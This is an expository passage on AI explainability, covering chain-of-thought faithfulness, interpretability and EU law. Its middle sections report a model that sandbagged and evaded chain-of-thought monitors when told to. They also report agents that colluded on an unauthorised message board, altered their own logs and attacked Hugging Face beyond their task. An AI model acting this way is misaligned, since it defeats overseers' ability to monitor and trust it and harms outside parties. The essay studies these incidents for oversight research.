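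Sarkar's "cannot" is therefore too strong, but his warning holds for ordinary use. Lindsey writes that failures of introspection "remain the norm" and that the details a model adds about a planted concept may be invented. Models can also misdescribe how they did a calculation. The planting experiments test whether a model can detect a planted state, which is much simpler than stating why it preferred one diagnosis to another.

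An explanation written afterwards can still be a good argument for the answer. Sarkar points out that if a model writes a spreadsheet formula, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, and can check that without knowing how the model came to write it. In Babic and Cohen's terms, the explanation may give a normative reason even when it doesn't give the motivating one.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

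A chain of thought is more likely than an explanation written afterward to show what led to the answer, because the model writes it first and computes the answer from text that includes it. Researchers test whether it does by adding a hint to a question, checking whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint on newer models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

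Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the answer moved to that option, and calculated

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

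Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and together they changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent. It ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it. The last two columns give the rates from two ways of judging the same chains of thought.

| Claim in the hint | Answers moved | Rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate, keywords and then three other models |
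|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this option by unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

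The keyword method accepts any chain that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A chain that mentions the professor but then argues independently for the same option would pass the keyword test and might fail Claude's, which probably explains much of the gap in the professor's row. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than in Anthropic's experiment by either method (74.8 or 94.8 per cent). Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A percentage from one of these studies therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hints were worded and how acknowledgement was judged.

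Some of the moved answers may be unrelated to the hint, since a model's answer to a hard question can change when almost anything in the prompt changes. Young's sixth hint added no text and only put the wrong option first, and 186 answers moved to that option. If accidental moves were that common with the other hints, 186 of the 650 answers in the table's top row would be accidents, and the model would have had no influence to mention. The rate in that row would then rise from 35.5 to about 50 per cent. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the lowest rate is also the least certain.

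A separate keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select an option, so a short answer without reasons is not necessarily evidence of suppression. Still, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not see the hint mentioned.

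### What an unmentioned hint proves

If adding a hint changes the answer, the answer depended on the hint, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete. The written steps may still have affected the answer, because the hint may have changed the steps and the steps may then have produced the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends chains of thought as explanations. In one example, a model was asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. After a hint about a professor, its answer changed from "no" to "yes" and its written steps changed too, but they did not mention the professor. The paper also applied other measures to chains that had failed the hint test, and some of those chains passed.

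This defence holds up better for checking the argument, since the steps are written out, than for detecting bias. If the professor's opinion determined which steps the model wrote, someone who reads only the steps will mistake the answer for an independent judgment.

The same problem appears without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary test questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful. This evidence is less direct than evidence from a hint experiment, because a contradiction suggests that something other than the stated reasoning determined the answer but doesn't show what.

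### The same test on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then added a plain statement pointing to a wrong option, such as "The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Correct without a hint | Fall in accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
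|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 74 points | 85% | almost never |

A model that follows such a statement may just be deferring to the user. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which studies medical models that read images, argues that earlier tests do not control for this deference. Deference could explain why the answers changed, but the explanations still omitted the main cause of the change. If a patient mentioned a friend's mistaken diagnosis, the model could repeat it with a medical argument, and the patient could mistake this for a second opinion.

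Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the written steps mattered. Each step quoted a phrase from the question, and they blacked out one quoted phrase at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10 per cent of these removals changed the answer, and they concluded that many steps did not drive the prediction. This does not follow, because the phrases may be redundant. One sample question describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a model might reach the diagnosis from any two of these signs. Removing one would then change nothing, as with the two-sign alarm.

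The paper also reports that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, meaning that the share of wrong answers they corrected was larger than the share of right answers they made wrong. ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers before the removals, so its share of corrected answers is based on very few questions. Over all the removals, accuracy fell slightly for every model.

The researchers found that one older type of bias had almost no effect. They gave the models three worked examples in which option B was always correct, and the models then chose B in at most 2 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that models were susceptible to such cues, so results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

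### When the answer needs the written steps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. It can recall a common diagnosis within that limit, but for a long calculation it usually has to write out intermediate results and use each one in the next step. If the model needs its chain of thought to get the answer, the chain must contain at least some of the steps that produce it. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that chains of thought can therefore remain very useful for monitoring even if they are not fully faithful. A monitor that looks for signs of cheating doesn't need a full account of the computation.

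Researchers call this weaker property *monitorability*, the extent to which the chain of thought contains the information needed to detect misbehaviour. It can change from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

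OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks", which fits the argument about necessary steps. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol does. But the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. According to the part of the card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this decrease was found in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions where nobody interferes with the model, so the evidence for it does not come only from tests of instructed evasion.

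The argument also assumes that models will keep needing text for long reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses "looped" transformers, which can pass data through the same layers several times before writing a token. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models did all their reasoning without writing any of it down.

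### What an agent's log establishes

Unlike a chain of thought, an agent's log records what the agent did. If the log shows that the agent searched a patient database at 14:02 and got three results, the search happened, whatever the agent wrote about it. Legal duties to keep logs concern records of this sort. But the log doesn't contain the reason for the search, and people who investigate an incident usually want to know both what the agent did and why.

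In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought, and on a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

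Investigators learned from these records that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Investigators could check these findings by tracing messages back to the actions that posted them, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

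Even so, agents had altered some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Execution records are less reliable when agents can interfere with the system that writes them, as these agents had learned to do.

### What the investigators inferred about motive

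An agent's motive, in this context, is whatever its action depended on, meaning what it was trying to get and what would have made it do something else. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that scored the agents' tasks, rather than to steal answers. Part of the evidence is that many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the code that would count as an answer. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained that code. They therefore had little use for stolen answers but a strong reason to study the scoring program.

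The rest of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR had AI systems label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Motive found in the transcript (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
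| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to show which motive came first, so the order depends on a further classification. It put the scorer first for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records first for about 30 per cent. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff did not have time to inspect the labels in detail. The labelling systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR says the labelling systems often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had misled the investigators.

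The chains of thought are strong evidence on some points. For example, they make it implausible that the agents mistook the attack for part of their assignment. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and ended, "We should continue." It's hard to see why a model would write that for show, and the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning even while they tried to alter their logs.

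When the same transcripts don't mention a motive, that is much weaker evidence. METR found that agents wrote very little about hiding from humans, as opposed to hiding from automated checks. The hint experiments show that a factor can change what a model does without appearing in its reasoning, so the lack of such text doesn't show whether avoiding human attention played a part. Agents also wouldn't mention some causes, such as effects of their training. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests from the board. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

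An investigator could test this kind of explanation the way Young tested hints, by changing one condition and rerunning the agents. For example, agents with solvable tasks might have ignored the message board. But about 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and METR had no access to it.

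## Tracing the computation, and models built to be readable

Rerunning an agent under changed conditions can show what its action depended on, but not how the network computed the action from those conditions. An investigator who has the weights can look for that computation inside the network, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. Developers can also avoid the search by training a model whose computation people can follow.

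### Changing the activity inside a network

The basic experiment is much like removing an input feature, but the researcher overwrites the activity of a component inside the network, such as a single unit, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. If the output changes, it depended on that component. The result also depends on what replaces the normal activity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses four replacements: zero, the component's average activity over other inputs, its activity on some other input, and its activity on an input chosen for the purpose (*patching*).

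The two-sign alarm has one hidden unit, max(0, 1 − A − B), and its output is 1 minus that unit's activity. The table shows the results for the patient with both signs, assuming that half of all patients have each sign, independently of the other.

| What replaces the unit's activity | New activity | Output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Average over all patients | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
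| Activity for a patient with high lactate only | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Activity for a patient with neither sign | 1 | 0 | no |

A researcher who never tried the last replacement would think the unit unimportant, although both signs reach the output only through it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Yavuz had a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting twelve selected neurons (units) to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. This doesn't show that the selected neurons store facts about capitals. When Yavuz gave them the values they had in questions about other capitals, the lead hardly changed. Their activity was nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The network depended on this signal, but nothing suggests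 that it had anything to do with a particular city.

Patching gave better evidence in three other small models. Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activity of twelve selected neurons with their activity on a question about who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba". Across the three models, patching the selected neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. Some of the effect was disruption, though, because patching in activity from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the correct answer.

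### From one prompt to an attribution graph

In experiments like these, someone has to pick out the neurons and guess what they do. Guessing is hard in a language model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for dealing with this problem, the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token.

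The researchers begin by training a substitute for part of the network. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with layers of ordinary units, which process the information at each token separately. The substitute replaces the ordinary units with a much larger number of *features*, few of which are active at any one time. At layer l, the features have activity

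aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ),

and the substitute imitates the output of the original units with

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ.

Here xₗ is the network's internal state at that layer, E and D are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the sum of the squared difference between ŷₗ and the original output and a penalty for active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest substitute had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "Texas" is their interpretation.

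A substitute of this kind often gives a different output from the original model. The best one for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, in a test that left out tokens the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add whatever the substitute missed at each layer as an *error node*, and copy the attention patterns from the original. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

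With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t.

The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. An attribution that satisfies completeness divides up the output in a similar way, but here the researchers also divide up the input to every intermediate feature. Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects. A pruning program keeps the nodes that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group related features by hand.

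The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original network, and researchers test it by intervening on that network. They might reverse the activity of a group of features and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Several paths ran in parallel. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On another, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promoted sums ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

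Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to describe addition through different processes, and that it picked up the description from explanations in its training data. The reply justifies the answer, since anyone can check the arithmetic, but it wrongly describes how the model computed it.

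The interventions support this, some more strongly than others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. That fits adding 9 + 9 for the last digit and leaving the tens alone, but carrying would also give 98 if 36 were misread as 39, so the answer doesn't rule out the schoolbook method. Better evidence is that the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly active while the last-digit path collapsed, because carrying has no step that estimates the whole sum and can't determine the tens digit before the ones digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into such figures.

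The same last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This supports the feature's label more strongly than another sum would have, because the effect matched the label in a quite different kind of text.

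### The same method on a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, were the strongest inputs to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. The pre-eclampsia features promoted visual disturbances as the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

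This is much closer to a reason than "pregnancy, high blood pressure". It includes an intermediate conclusion, and the intervention shows that the suggestion depended on that conclusion. A doctor who had ruled out pre-eclampsia with another test would know to disregard the suggestion.

In another, less clear case, a man had growing fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure promoted this question and received input from his symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood, also promoted it but received only weak input from the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

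### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs from their 2025 method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own impression, and the published cases come from that quarter.

One reason the graphs can fail is that they take the attention patterns as given. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph for the answer "B" showed little more than that the model had found the correct option at B, and did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Medical exam questions often have this format, including those that Afolabi and colleagues used to test models' written explanations.

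The graphs also show only active features by default, but a feature can matter because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and it answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because other features suppress them. In the two-sign alarm, an extreme case, the only hidden unit is off for a patient with both signs, so a graph of active units would show nothing between the inputs and the output.

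Error nodes leave another gap, because nobody can interpret them or trace what produced them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a disguised request for malware, it refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the disguised words was an error node.

Where a graph exists, it matches the original network fairly well over short distances. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). But the differences grew over further layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially unreliable.

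Tracing is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, and follow-up experiments take more time. Anthropic estimated a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. At two hours each, tracing the roughly 235 alerts that the sepsis system COMPOSER produces each month would take 470 hours of expert time, or about three full-time jobs. No nurse could wait two hours for the result, so tracing is better suited to investigating an accident afterwards than to explaining every alarm as it happens.

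### Several circuits for one behaviour

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit. It used networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a program to list every candidate explanation. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

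The alarm's hidden unit shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. One engineer might call the unit a detector for healthy patients, which silences the alarm when neither sign is present. Another might say that the network counts the signs and stops at one, because 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B) equals min(1, A + B). Both descriptions fit all four patients, and no experiment on those patients could support one over the other.

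Yavuz found several circuits for one behaviour in ordinary language models. For each question where patching twelve neurons had changed the model's preferred answer, he tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. Fewer than twelve were usually enough. In the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

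Redundancy of this kind is a fact about the network, and a careful account could list both subsets. Disagreement that comes from the analyst's choices is more serious. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for the circuit that lets GPT-2 small, an early language model, identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. He varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement for removed components and the measure of success, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers performed the task and how widely the computation was spread.

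Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the circuits, was that the work happens in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 per cent, was that it happens in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

This disagreement arises partly because some settings select much larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits, 38 per cent of pairs disagreed, so the search does find something real. The study covers one old model and one task, and over half of the circuits came from a single measure of success. But an investigator who used only one combination of settings would have seen a definite answer and no sign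 of the others.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is more reassuring. In language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, it found circuits that differed in structure but could replace one another. If that were generally true, it would hardly matter which one an investigator found. Mahale tested whether his circuits were also interchangeable and found that their behaviour was almost unrelated. The results may conflict because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs while keeping the task the same, whereas Mahale changed the analysis. Mahale's result is more relevant to two auditors who examine the same model with different settings.

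### Models whose record is the computation

A *scoring system* avoids these problems by being small enough to print. It gives a whole number of points for each finding, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off. The two-sign alarm can be written exactly as a scoring system, with one point for high lactate, one for low blood pressure and an alarm at one point or more. An alarm that needs both signs has the same points but a cut-off of two, so the printed cut-off distinguishes two alarms for which SHAP gave identical scores. A nurse who reads "lactate 1, blood pressure 1, total 2, alarm at 1" on a panel can see that the alarm would still sound without the lactate result.

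An *additive model* replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

A doctor can see from the curve for age how much each extra year adds to the score. The pneumonia model that lowered its risk estimate for patients with asthma was broadly of this type.

Neither design suits images, because a single pixel has no meaning that would justify assigning it points. A *prototype network* uses a neural network to compare patches of a new image with patches stored from its training images, and adds up the weighted similarities. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, discusses a network by Barnett and colleagues (2021) that examines mammograms in this case-based way, modelled on how radiologists reason. He distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which uses only simple models, from a moderate version that combines deep learning with readable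 parts. He doubts that the strong version is feasible in medicine and favours the moderate one.

### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the moderate approach to language. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights that has a layer of named concepts just before its output. An automatic system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts, and training taught the model to use them. The score ℓ for a possible next token is then an exact sum,

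ℓ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ,

where φₖ is the contribution of concept k and ρ is whatever the concepts do not cover. If "infection" contributes 0.8 to the score for the word "sepsis", then setting that concept to zero lowers the score by exactly 0.8.

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that its scores predict, to within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for those interventions. SHAP and similar methods often fail on validity because they run the model on inputs unlike its training data. Steerling learned by filling in masked tokens, so an input with a masked word resembles its training data, and masking is a fair way to test what the word contributed.

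Both conditions depend on which interventions are chosen. For the two-sign alarm, scores of 0 for both signs correctly predict the effect of masking either sign alone but not the effect of masking both, even if the model was trained to handle masked entries. A vendor who calls a record faithful in this sense should therefore say which interventions the claim covers.

### What readability costs

Rudin, whose argument against post-hoc explanation appeared earlier, also holds that readable models often match complex ones when the data are tables of meaningful features. The alarm supports her, since the scoring system makes the same decisions as the network. A small change to the task removes the match. Suppose doctors already watch patients with both signs closely, so the hospital wants an alarm for exactly one sign. An additive score c + aA + bB with cut-off t would then have to satisfy

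c + a ≥ t and c + b ≥ t (alarm for one sign),

c < t and c + a + b < t (silence for neither or both).

Adding the inequalities in the top line gives 2c + a + b ≥ 2t, and adding those in the bottom line gives 2c + a + b < 2t. No choice of points can satisfy both, so any such model gets at least one of the four patients wrong.

Adding a term for the combination solves the problem, because A + B − 2AB is 1 when exactly one of the two signs is present and 0 otherwise. One extra term is easy to read, but 40 measurements have 780 possible pairs, and a model that needed most of them would not be readable in practice. Whether a readable model is less accurate therefore depends on how much the features interact in a particular task, and a hospital can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing them on new patients.

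For language models, the best evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues' comparison of models trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer imposes a small penalty that doesn't grow as models get larger. They also report that Steerling comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't isolate the effect of making a model readable, because the gap could equally come from Steerling's use of less training computing power or from other differences in design. All these results come from the model's developer, and the largest model has eight billion weights, so they are weak evidence of how large the penalty would be at the scale of the leading commercial systems.

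### Readable sums of unclear features

A scoring system adds up measurements such as lactate and blood pressure, which have a meaning outside the model, while Steerling adds up concepts computed by billions of other weights. The exact sum covers only the last step, so a record might show that "infection" contributed 0.8 to "sepsis" without showing how the model got from the patient's chart to "infection". Masking parts of the chart would show which entries that concept depended on, but the computation in between is as opaque as in any other language model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers specified questions about the model and doesn't make the whole model understandable.

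The prototype network has the same gap. It may match a patch of a mammogram to a stored patch from a malignant case, but a neural network calculates the resemblance. A radiologist who sees the two patches side by side may assume that the shape of the edge matters, even though the network is responding to brightness.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score would still predict exactly what happens when someone changes the concept, so the record would pass the test of agreement, but a reader wouldn't know that gender had influenced the output. Their full definition of an interpretable model therefore also requires accurate descriptions of the concepts, which the arithmetic can't guarantee. An auditor could check for this leak by giving the model pairs of texts that differ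 only in a person's gender and seeing whether the "sports" score changes, but, as with the hospital tag on the X-rays, someone has to suspect the leak first.

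## What regulators and courts ask for

A person turned down by a model usually can't test it for a suspected leak, as an auditor can, and learns only what the law requires the company to disclose. Legal rules use phrases such as "the logic involved" or "principal reasons" and rarely mention attributions or counterfactuals, so companies and judges have to work out which records satisfy them.

### A refused phone contract

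In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting" in it. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company still disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna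 refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the explanation given to CK lacked detail and, worse, did not match the decision. The information she had received, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on profiling that classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The city had accepted the explanation, and CK had no means of checking it.

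An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed the minimum that the company should disclose so that the woman it had scored could check its account. The company would give her the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. It would also list the scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this kind of information, because without it a company could give any account it liked.

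### What would meet the court's standard

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. A company must provide this explanation even if its model is complicated. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, and they can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

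"Actually applied" in effect requires an explanation to be faithful, not merely plausible. The court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the profiling behind the refusal gave a different result from the one it had sent to CK. The "equal weighting" statement would have been a poor explanation even if it had been accurate, because different rules can give factors equal weight. The alarm that needs either sign and the alarm that needs both weight the two signs equally, but a patient with only one sign sets off only the first.

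The court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An exact decision tree for a neural network, or a list of its active units, would therefore fail, even though no explanation could be more faithful to the network. The expert's formula would also fail if the company only sent it to CK.

A LIME formula is short, but it describes a second model fitted to the company's model, so the company would have to show that the two agree on the cases that matter to the customer. Exact Shapley values describe the company's own model, but they probably don't convey its "principles", because a customer can't tell from them what the model would have done with different data.

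The court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This amounts to giving one or more counterfactual explanations. The court left the decision to the Vienna judges, so its suggestion allows counterfactuals but does not require them.

A counterfactual explanation is also hard to reconcile with another part of the judgment, which requires that the explanation let people understand which of their data the company used. In the law school example of Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged although the network used it. CK might likewise learn that a higher income would have changed the result and never learn that her address counted as well. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states a slightly broader requirement,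 that people must be able to understand which data the company used "and how they have been used", while the corresponding paragraph of the English judgment mentions only which data.

A company could meet both demands by combining two records: a list of the data that entered the calculation, which the system can log as it runs, and a few counterfactuals computed on the model that made the decision. A hypothetical explanation for CK, short but specific enough for her to contest, might read: "We used your age, sex, address and payment record. At an address in the neighbouring district, you would have passed."

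CK would still have to trust that the two lines were true. The court did not give customers a general right to the formula or to other people's scores. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judgment struck down an Austrian rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority with the formula and the data can rerun the case, which partly addresses the worry about explainers who have something to lose. But the process is slow. CK won her first ruling in October 2019, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice sent her case back to Vienna for judges there to apply its ruling.

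### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Three of its articles, each written for a different reader, cover records for systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice dangerous situations and monitor how the system performs in use. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the article lists minimum contents: when the system was used, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. A reason for the match is not on the list. The required logs are execution records, so a line such as "14:02, model version 3.1, score 7, alarm" would be consistent with the article without naming any factor that led to the alarm.

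Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so it isn't clear that a vendor has to build them. A nurse can interpret a sepsis score to a useful extent without a list of the factors behind it, if she knows the cut-off and how often patients who score above it have sepsis.

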